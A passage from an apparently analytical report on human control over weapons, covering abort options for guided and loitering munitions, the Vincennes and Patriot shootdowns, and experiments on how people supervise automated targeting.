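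The bridge was still a military objective, so whether the second shot was unlawful depends on weighing the expected deaths against the advantage of destroying the bridge at that moment. Amnesty International concludes that the shot appears to have violated Article 57, and points out that NATO never argued that the bridge was important enough to justify those deaths. The bridge would still have been there later, and NATO did not claim that a military train was about to cross, though it could have argued that sending another crew later meant another dangerous flight.

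The ICTY committee found too little evidence to open an investigation into the first shot. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, and their report gives no reasons for either view, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Their conclusion does not answer Amnesty International, because the committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation. An armed force can breach its duty to cancel an attack without anyone committing a crime that a prosecutor would pursue.

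Teaching slides by Giugni (2024) for the Australian Civil-Military Centre still present the case to students and ask what could have prevented it. A standing rule could have prevented the second strike without the help of technology. Under such a rule, a crew that hit something unexpected would lose its authority to continue until a commander with a fresh account of the scene renewed it. Unlike the crew in the warehouse example, the Grdelica crew had time to ask, and a required call would have forced someone to consider the train.

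### How crews call off a weapon today

An enemy may jam a weapon's data link in either direction, and even a good link delays both the picture and the command to abort. Suppose each takes half a second to arrive, and the weapon must receive the command at least two seconds before impact. The operator must then press the button at least 2.5 seconds before impact, when the screen shows the scene as it was 3 seconds before impact. If the operator needs two seconds to recognise civilians and decide, the civilians must be in the camera's view at least 5 seconds before impact. A link through a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the Earth, adds about a quarter of a second each way just for the signal to travel.

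The weapon's next move depends largely on whether it still has an engine. The AGM-130 drops its rocket motor before the final approach and glides, so it cannot climb away and circle back. The crew can only steer it to empty ground within reach. Seven seconds is too little time to look for a spot, so a careful crew picks one before launch.

People have much longer to call off a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. *Modern, mature, powerful*, a page by its maker, RTX, gives its range as 1,000 miles. Flying that far takes nearly two hours at 240 metres a second, a typical speed for a missile that flies somewhat slower than sound. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), by the US Navy's aviation procurement command, NAVAIR, the Block IV version can receive new orders by satellite, switch to any of 15 stored targets or to any GPS coordinates, and circle an area while it waits. If a school reopens in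 the target building an hour before impact, people have time to telephone a headquarters, consult a lawyer and redirect the missile.

Somebody still has to notice the school. NAVAIR describes the missile's camera as a way to report battle damage, so news of a change may have to come from a drone, a satellite or a person near the target. The 15 alternatives are also targets, so a crew that sends the missile to one of them needs up-to-date information about that place too. Coordinates in open sea would be safer, if the missile can reach them.

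Makers of loitering munitions advertise the abort option most heavily. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* lists civilians suddenly appearing as a reason for the operator to send SkyStriker, an Israeli munition, back to circling. Israel Defense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* reports that the operator can abort up to two seconds before impact, attack again later, or order the munition home. A 2025 Elbit Systems brochure gives a diving speed of up to 300 knots, or 154 metres a second. At that speed, the munition is 309 metres from the target two seconds before impact.

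Whether it can pull up in that distance depends on how steeply it is diving. To level out from a dive at angle θ in time t, a weapon flying at speed v needs an acceleration of at least

a = v × tan(θ/2) / t

if gravity is left out. At 154 metres a second with two seconds left, that is about twice the acceleration of gravity for a 30-degree dive and four and a half times for a 60-degree one. Elbit Systems may mean the two-second limit to apply only to slower or shallower dives. An operator would need to know which.

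Switchblade is an American munition that soldiers launch from a tube. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AeroVironment gains U.S. Air Force order for Switchblade loitering munition systems, services* describes how an operator confirms the target on live video, then sends a command that arms the warhead and locks the munition's path. The operator can still call off the strike after that. According to Warrior Maven, the munition homes in on the pixels that show the target. That lock keeps the munition on a truck but does not detect a child beside it, so the operator has to keep watching the rest of the picture.

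Every weapon has a last point at which it can turn away from its target. For the Switchblade 300, this is reportedly four seconds before impact, or about 180 metres away at its top speed of 160 kilometres an hour. Some of the advertising overstates what is possible. Seapower describes the larger Switchblade 600 as allowing an abort "at any time", and Janes quotes the maker of Mini Harpy, another Israeli munition, as promising that operators can stop an attack "at any stage".

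| Weapon | What the crew can see in flight | What they can order | Last chance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | Nothing from the shell | Nothing | Firing |
| AGM-130 | Live picture from the nose | A new aim point | A few seconds before impact, depending on how far it must move |
| Tomahawk Block IV | Images of damage; other sensors must watch the target | New coordinates, or wait | Late in the flight, exact limit not public |
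| SkyStriker | Camera picture | Abort, go round, attack again, return | Two seconds before impact, as advertised |
| Switchblade 300 | Live colour and infrared video | Abort, choose another target, self-destruct | Four seconds before impact, as reported |

A munition's ability to circle again may matter more than a late deadline for aborting. An officer who diverts a glide bomb loses the weapon and perhaps the mission, which is a reason to hesitate over a flash of movement that may be nothing. If the munition can resume circling, a false alarm uses only a minute or so of battery or fuel, so operators have less reason to hesitate when they are unsure. At Grdelica, such a munition could have circled until the train had crossed. But the officer would still have had to notice the train several seconds before impact, and an abort button would not have changed the decision to fire the second weapon.

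### Strikes that people did call off

There is little public evidence of successful aborts. By 2013 American soldiers had reportedly waved off Switchblades more than a dozen times to avoid civilian casualties. A press release from AeroVironment, the maker, quotes an Army official who called the munition's ability to limit such casualties its main attraction. These reports make it credible that all six steps can work in combat. But the count omits the date, place and seconds remaining for each abort, so it does not show how close the aborts came to failing. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often civilians appeared and the operator missed them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch* describes a soldier aborting because a sniper has left a rooftop, but that example is imaginary.

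Crews also hold fire before launch. In *Press Conference*, Shea and Wilby (1999) said on the third day of the Kosovo campaign that aircraft fired only when NATO was confident they would hit accurately. Some aircraft had returned from the first operation, apparently without releasing their weapons.

Failures to stop an attack leave much better records than successes. A strike on a train leaves bodies, wreckage and survivors, and journalists and investigators come to the scene. NATO released 23,614 air munitions in the Kosovo campaign, and Human Rights Watch could document about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents, largely from what people on the ground had seen. When a crew steers a weapon into a hillside, the crater looks like a miss. The people who were spared may never learn that they were in danger, and the armed force keeps the recording.

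That force can then choose what to publish. Both it and a company selling a munition have reason to publicize successful diversions, so the few publicly known successes may be the cases that look best. Readers therefore cannot safely conclude from the known disasters that intervention rarely works, or from a promotional account that it usually does. A log of every abort and every missed change, with the seconds remaining in each case, would be better evidence. Such a record is missing even for Grdelica. The tapes Clark showed lacked the usual running clock, and the US Air Force said the attacking aircraft's own video was no longer available.

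## Air-defence crews who did not stop: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, whose computers track aircraft by radar and control the ship's missiles, recorded the airliner's position, height and speed throughout, along with many of the buttons the crew pressed. This kind of record is missing for Grdelica. The tapes show that the crew fired despite having good reason to doubt that they were under attack.

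In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews operating the American ground-based Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. They had worse information than the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, because Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as incoming missiles.

In these cases, the reason to stop the attack existed from the beginning, because none of the aircraft threatened the crews that fired on them. To learn this in time to hold fire, the crews depended on the same steps as the crew in the warehouse attack.

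### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared tapes from the USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, the ship was firing at Iranian gunboats. The airport was both civilian and military, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there. American commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The crew also remembered the USS Stark, on which an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors the year before.

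The crew fought from a dark room full of consoles. Captain William Rogers concentrated on the gunboats and relied on an air-warfare officer beside him to follow the aircraft. That officer relied on petty officers, who read each aircraft's data from small displays. They could also check an aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a radio signal with a code. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II or Mode III, and civilian aircraft answer in Mode III.

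The times below are in GMT and the distances in nautical miles, each 1.85 kilometres.

| Time | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III | Mark it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Send the first radio warning and get no answer |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Report a Mode II code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
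| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Get approval to fire at 20 miles after a warning; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers lets it pass the 20-mile mark without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 miles at 11,230 feet, then 14 miles at 12,000 feet | Report that it is descending and speeding up; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
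| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

The airliner climbed from take-off until the missile hit it. It sent the correct Mode III code throughout and stayed inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide, three or four miles from the centre line. It had left 27 minutes late. The ship's crew had flight schedules in the room, but *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) reports that a sailor who checked them did not find the flight, partly because of the darkness, the delay and a difference in time zones.

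### How an airliner became a diving F-14

The F-14 label probably came from the way one console handled IFF replies. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on the screen as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the airliner, but the area from which the console accepted IFF replies stayed over the airport until the operator moved it by hand. The console then received a Mode II reply, most likely from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day could carry such a signal unusually far. Aegis's main computers never linked a Mode II code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the aircraft on the large screens.

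The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed data on aircraft to the senior officers. In the last half-minute before Rogers fired, the coordinator used every gap on the voice circuit to report that the aircraft was losing height, and was shouting by the end. The coordinator's own display showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have read out the falling range and listeners took it for the height, or that the coordinator may have confused the two figures. After the attack, the crew reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it did not fall to that height until about half a minute after the missile hit.

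A reused track number may also have misled the crew. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. When the ships' computers matched the two tracks over a data link, the Vincennes adopted the frigate's number. Three minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the link, now assigned to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the aircraft that now had the number, an American jet approaching its carrier.

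The US Department of Defense investigation found no mix-up over the link, because no two aircraft had the same track number at once, but someone could still have used the airliner's old number, 4474. The tapes show that at 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to another aircraft flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, while Aegis had it at about 380. The old number may well explain the wrong speed. It explains the reported descent less well, because the system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, and the reports of falling altitude continued until launch.

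A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist studied the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They thought it could be explained by stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously make the data fit. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and coming to attack, and an attacking aircraft might be expected to dive. The ship was also turning hard at 30 knots to bring a working gun to bear, and books and equipment were falling off the desks.

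The air-warfare officer then passed on the coordinator's mistake without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said of the petty officers. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, pointed out that a quick look at the display in front of the officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer trusted colleagues over the machine, so this was not automation bias.

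### Chances to hold fire

Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles. At 380 knots, it took about 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles away to 10, and comparing two height readings takes a few seconds. The crew lost more than those few seconds at the firing controls, where one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles. The system rejected each request because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. Nobody is recorded as using the delay to check the aircraft's height.

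The display made the check less likely. Rogers and the senior officers looked mainly at four large screens, which could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its current altitude. They had to look away to a small numerical readout to find the altitude, and they could not tell from a single reading whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

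Two people came close to correcting the mistake. One officer saw that the aircraft was climbing slowly, jumped up and told Rogers it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the matter went no further. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson concluded that the aircraft was civilian. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But Cox writes that Carlson assumed the more advanced Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment.

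The senior officers disagreed about whether the correct height would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought a single piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. His view is hard to accept in full, since Fogarty calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. But Crowe was right that little could have convinced the crew that the airliner was harmless. They were under a standing instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crowe defended Rogers's right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

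The instruction reversed the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I. Crist said that Central Command would correct the instruction.

### Patriot's two modes

An air-defence crew can also read its screen correctly and be wrong about what is in the sky. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

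A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The risk of hitting a friendly aircraft was small at that altitude, and commanders would have accepted it in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. It also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, so their choice was close to all or nothing.

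When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile requires steps that people cannot carry out quickly enough. Hawley later heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the army became more confident in the mode after the war. In 1992 Hawley urged army developers to be cautious and wrote a paper on the problem, *The Human Side of Automation*, but "got nowhere". The army's laboratory published a paper with that title, by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, only in 2005, after the shootdowns.

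### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

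The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the symbol was wrong. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in service around the world. A jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

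An IFF reply, encrypted or unencrypted, would have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's encrypted system had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted system, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may be why they never received the codes. It also meant that they had no wider picture of which aircraft were overhead.

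The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. In the warehouse example, another crew took 36 seconds to stop a missile already in flight, but they had a drone's picture of the family and could ask a commander. The Patriot crew had a symbol, and every check available to them agreed with it. The missing IFF reply looked like independent confirmation, but the software had already used it to classify the aircraft as a missile.

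The inquiry found that if the crew had waited before firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general, with little attention to the threat from Iraq or to false alarms.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to check each target before the system fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could track a target and select it for engagement but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

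In April 2003 a Patriot radar falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

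The safeguard depended on everyone remembering that "ready" meant "fire". Putting the batteries in semi-automatic mode, where preparing and firing are separate acts, would have been safer, though it might have been too slow against a real ballistic missile. The army could also have kept automatic mode and reworded the order so that anyone giving it had to say they wanted to shoot.

The confusion also endangered Patriot crews. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, an F-16, whose pilot attacked a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Like the Patriot crews, the pilot was reacting to an apparent threat and could not reliably tell whose it was.

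### Why the crews trusted a system that was usually right

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that knew this had reason to trust the system when it identified a target as a missile.

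But friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or roughly 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. Suppose that Patriot recognised every real missile and misclassified only one friendly sortie in 4,500. It would have classified about 99.98 per cent of friendly sorties correctly, but nine of its 18 warnings would have been false alarms.

The rate of false alarms is not public, but the two shootdowns do not necessarily mean that errors were common. The board points out that about 60 Patriot units could in principle have observed each of the 41,000 flights, or around 2.5 million observations in total. Two fatal mistakes in that many is fewer than one in a million, though the true rate was higher because no battery could see every aircraft. A crew could still have served through the whole war without seeing a false alarm, and so would not have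 learned from experience alone to expect one.

The warnings about anti-radiation missiles deserved even less trust than those about ballistic missiles. The board's summary mentions no real attack on a Patriot by an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every such warning was false, however accurate the software was in general. Crews needed to know how often each symbol was right in this war, which they could not learn from an instruction to trust the system.

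Long quiet watches made the problem worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who received the question in 2004, thought the army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. Someone who controls each step of an engagement practises the whole task every time, whereas a supervisor mostly watches and then has to judge within a minute whether the machine has made an error the supervisor may never have seen.

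### Would it have been better to remove the human?

The Vincennes shootdown looks like a good case for removing people from the decision. Aegis had the correct height, speed and IFF code for the aircraft. The crew introduced the errors, including a shouted report that the aircraft was diving when it was climbing.

However, Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner either. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. An automatic Aegis's response would have depended on its rules. The ship's one active rule for marking unknown aircraft as enemies by their flight data applied above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, so it would not have marked Flight 655, or a real F-14 at the same height and speed. If the Navy had instead programmed the computer to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that came within 10 miles and ignored warnings,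 the system would have shot down the airliner even without a frightened petty officer's input.

The Patriot cases are more direct evidence against removing people. Software working alone would also have fired at the Tornado, perhaps sooner than the crew did, because the aircraft met all the criteria. The F/A-18 shootdown came close to testing what happens without people. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired at a nonexistent missile without a further human decision.

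A rule that requires human involvement does not work much better. People took part in every one of these engagements, and on the Vincennes a dozen or more had access to data about the aircraft. Approval by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado added little, because the crew had no information that the software lacked. Crews may have prevented other shootdowns by hesitating, but neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board reports how many Patriot engagements crews called off, so nobody outside the armed forces can tell how often that happened.

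A human check helps when the person has different evidence from the machine and time to compare the two. The Vincennes already had both kinds of evidence, so it might have been enough to require someone to read the recorded altitude aloud before the captain fired. At the Patriot battery, a second person looking at the same symbol would have agreed with the first, so the crew needed a connection to somebody who knew where the Tornados were.

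According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the way American forces bought and developed software was central to both disasters. Contractors typically built the software from a set of requirements, and its users tried it only near the end, when changes had become difficult and expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. This account explains why crews had awkward displays and modes, but consulting them earlier would not have revealed everything they needed. Sailors testing Aegis on the open ocean, for example, might never have asked for a quick way to recognise an airliner leaving an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft.

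### Why missile defence is the hardest place for a veto

In the warehouse attack, a crew in doubt could turn the missile away and lose little except the chance to destroy some rockets that day, but an air-defence crew that holds fire may be killed. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Every Patriot crew in 2003 had reason to fear being responsible for similar deaths.

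A simple calculation shows how far this tilts the decision. Let p be the probability that the target is a real missile, M the number of people it would kill if the crew held fire, and F the number a mistaken shot would kill. Firing costs fewer lives on average if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a crew must decide whether a target is a missile that would kill 30 soldiers or an aircraft carrying two people. The crew should fire if the chance that it is a missile is above 2 in 32, or about 6 per cent. If half of the warnings were false, as in the earlier example, firing at every one would still save lives on balance, but half of the engagements would kill two airmen. With 290 people on the aircraft, the threshold rises to 91 per cent, but a crew will apply that threshold only if it has considered that the target might be an airliner.

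The formula assumes that the crew must choose at once, but the best way to save both groups is to avoid that choice. If ten more seconds would show whether a track is turning towards an airfield, and the interceptor could still reach a real missile after the delay, waiting adds no risk. Firing early and aborting if new information arrives also adds no risk, provided that the interceptor responds in time. An armed force can work out these margins beforehand for each kind of threat, and could then tell crews how long they can safely wait instead of training them to fire as early as possible in every case.

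Some missiles leave almost no time to decide. Crowe said the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran had placed along the Strait of Hormuz, needed only seconds to reach its target. A ship that waited for an officer to understand the threat, consult others and approve fire could respond too late. Singapore has raised this difficulty in UN talks on autonomous weapons. For such threats, people can usefully decide beforehand when to switch on automatic fire, in which direction, and against targets moving at what speeds. They must also keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area, because nobody will have time to recognise one.

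Such a clean separation was not possible in the Persian Gulf, where air corridors covered more than half the area and over a thousand commercial flights crossed each week. Rogers was also not facing a Silkworm missile. The aircraft took seven minutes to reach the point where he fired, and he knew about it for almost four of those minutes, so the extreme case of a Silkworm attack does not excuse a missing check here.

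### What changed after the shootdowns

After Flight 655, Fogarty recommended strengthening the position of the officer who coordinated the ship's own air defence. On the voyage out to the Gulf, Rogers, the captain, had left that job to a less experienced officer when he moved the most experienced air-warfare officer to the seat beside his own. The officer in that seat also had to talk to headquarters by radio during the fight, and Fogarty recommended giving the radio work to somebody else. He also wanted crews to train with simulated airliners close to hostile targets, and asked the Navy to make the console's IFF area follow the selected aircraft.

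The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns concentrated on technology, training and rules, and their published summaries do not call for larger crews. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations, which included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for any IFF failure, and better coordination between flight planners and air-defence operators. These measures would help a Patriot crew hold fire by giving it a correct reply to its IFF signal, without requiring the crew to doubt its system.

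The Defense Science Board wanted a larger change in how people operate Patriot, with "more operator involvement and control" supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for protected corridors through which aircraft could return to base, and was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed encrypted IFF after it performed poorly in many exercises. Giving operators more control would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew approved the shot. The recommendation makes more sense when combined with the better displays and connections that the board also wanted.

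Hawley's team worked on the training problem, including in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006). Their work reflects Hawley's view that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon by hand, and that crews therefore need practice at spotting the automation's mistakes. Progress seems to have been limited, as Hawley still thought in 2017 that the army had not fully grasped how badly Safeguard's kind of automation suited the conditions in which Patriot operates.

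### Who takes the blame

A US Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. It held that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board was judging with hindsight. The crews had done what the army had trained them to do, and the director had not meant to fire at all.

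The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. When a person is kept in the loop mainly so that someone is accountable, the public sees a human decision even though the system left that person almost nothing to decide.

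The tactical director fits this description well, but the Vincennes case fits it less closely because the American authorities punished nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigation faulted the air-warfare officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. But the US Department of Defense ordered Central Command to withdraw the one administrative censure it had issued, and Rogers later received a medal. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

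Even so, the official account shielded the machine from blame in the way Elish describes. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent because it had functioned as designed, and attributed the crew's errors largely to stress. *Machine Failing* criticises this narrow idea of software failure, in which a system fails only if it does not meet its specification. By that standard, a screen designed without the altitude counts as working, and the only mistake is the officer's failure to look at the other display.

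Elish's argument does not excuse every operator, and these crews differed a good deal in how much control they had. Lustig had more than a minute to read the aircraft's true height on a console within reach, so it is fair to ask why he did not. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no information in front of them that contradicted the symbol. Blaming them would leave the classification criteria, the missing codes and the training unchanged for the next crew.

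## Experiments on people who supervise automated targeting

After a shootdown, investigators have to reconstruct from tapes and memories why a crew did not stop the attack. In an experiment, researchers know the correct decision in every case because they designed the task. They can also change one condition at a time, such as whether participants get a machine's advice. But most participants are students or members of the public, and their decisions don't put lives at risk.

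### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. Although they were extensively trained and had every reason to do well, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review published by the US National Academies, describes his simulated radar display, the Clock Test, in which participants watched a pointer tick round a dial and looked for occasional double jumps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one tick a second, roughly one movement in 150 was a double jump.

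Participants' accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Many later researchers found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement. According to the National Academies' review, it is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes. The missile in the warehouse attack flew for only 40 seconds, too short for such a decline to matter, but the drone had watched the site for an hour before the launch.

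Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. The National Academies' review finds that the second explanation often fits better, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, raises a third possibility, that observers stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or doze. The explanation matters to designers because a sharper picture helps an operator who cannot make out the figures at the gate, but does little for one who has learned from hundreds of uneventful attacks to assume that such figures are always soldiers.

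People are also more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In a 1969 experiment that the 2025 review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 per cent. When they were rarer, participants missed a larger share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. If circumstances change in one attack in 200, an operator is looking for something a quarter as common as the rarest target in that experiment.

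### Taking over from automation

An operator who notices that something is wrong must still work out what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped with the decisions and then failed. Participants who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, most likely because they had been taking in the system's answers passively instead of working out their own. The effect was smaller when participants had kept more control of the task.

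The number of weapons a person supervises also affects performance. Cummings and Guerlain tested this in a simulated future control station for Tomahawk cruise missiles, where operators supervised missiles in flight. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports the results. Groups of 13 or 14 people each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets appearing every four minutes or every two. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both rates of new targets. Air-traffic control studies found a similar limit at about 16 aircraft.

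This result does not justify giving one person 12 missiles to supervise. The participants did high-level planning, and planning for 12 missiles is much easier than watching 12 video feeds for civilians. They also had minutes between new targets, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto an automatic launch, according to Cummings and colleagues.

Engineers often estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise with a formula of this kind:

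N = 1 + a / (b + w)

where a is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention, b is how long the operator needs to deal with it, and w is how long it waits before the operator turns to it. With invented figures, if a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, and the operator always responds at once, one person can supervise ten. If each drone waits 20 seconds, the number falls to four.

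In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that estimates of how many vehicles one operator could supervise fell by up to 67 per cent when they included the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator's attention. Loss of situation awareness caused the largest share of this waiting. Even in a highly automated system that needed a person only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 per cent. This second figure is more worrying for targeting, because a weapon with a human on the loop does not pause until the operator attends to it. An operator who turns to it 20 seconds late may find that it has already struck.

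### Overruling a machine that is wrong

The largest experiments with military participants suggest that soldiers trust targeting software less than many lawyers fear. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, based on a close copy of a real decision-support system (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The difference was largest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

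Shereshevsky is right that many writers have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it. Participants in this experiment trusted the software less than they trusted officers, but they may still have trusted both too much. To learn whether people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers have to plant mistakes and count how many participants follow them.

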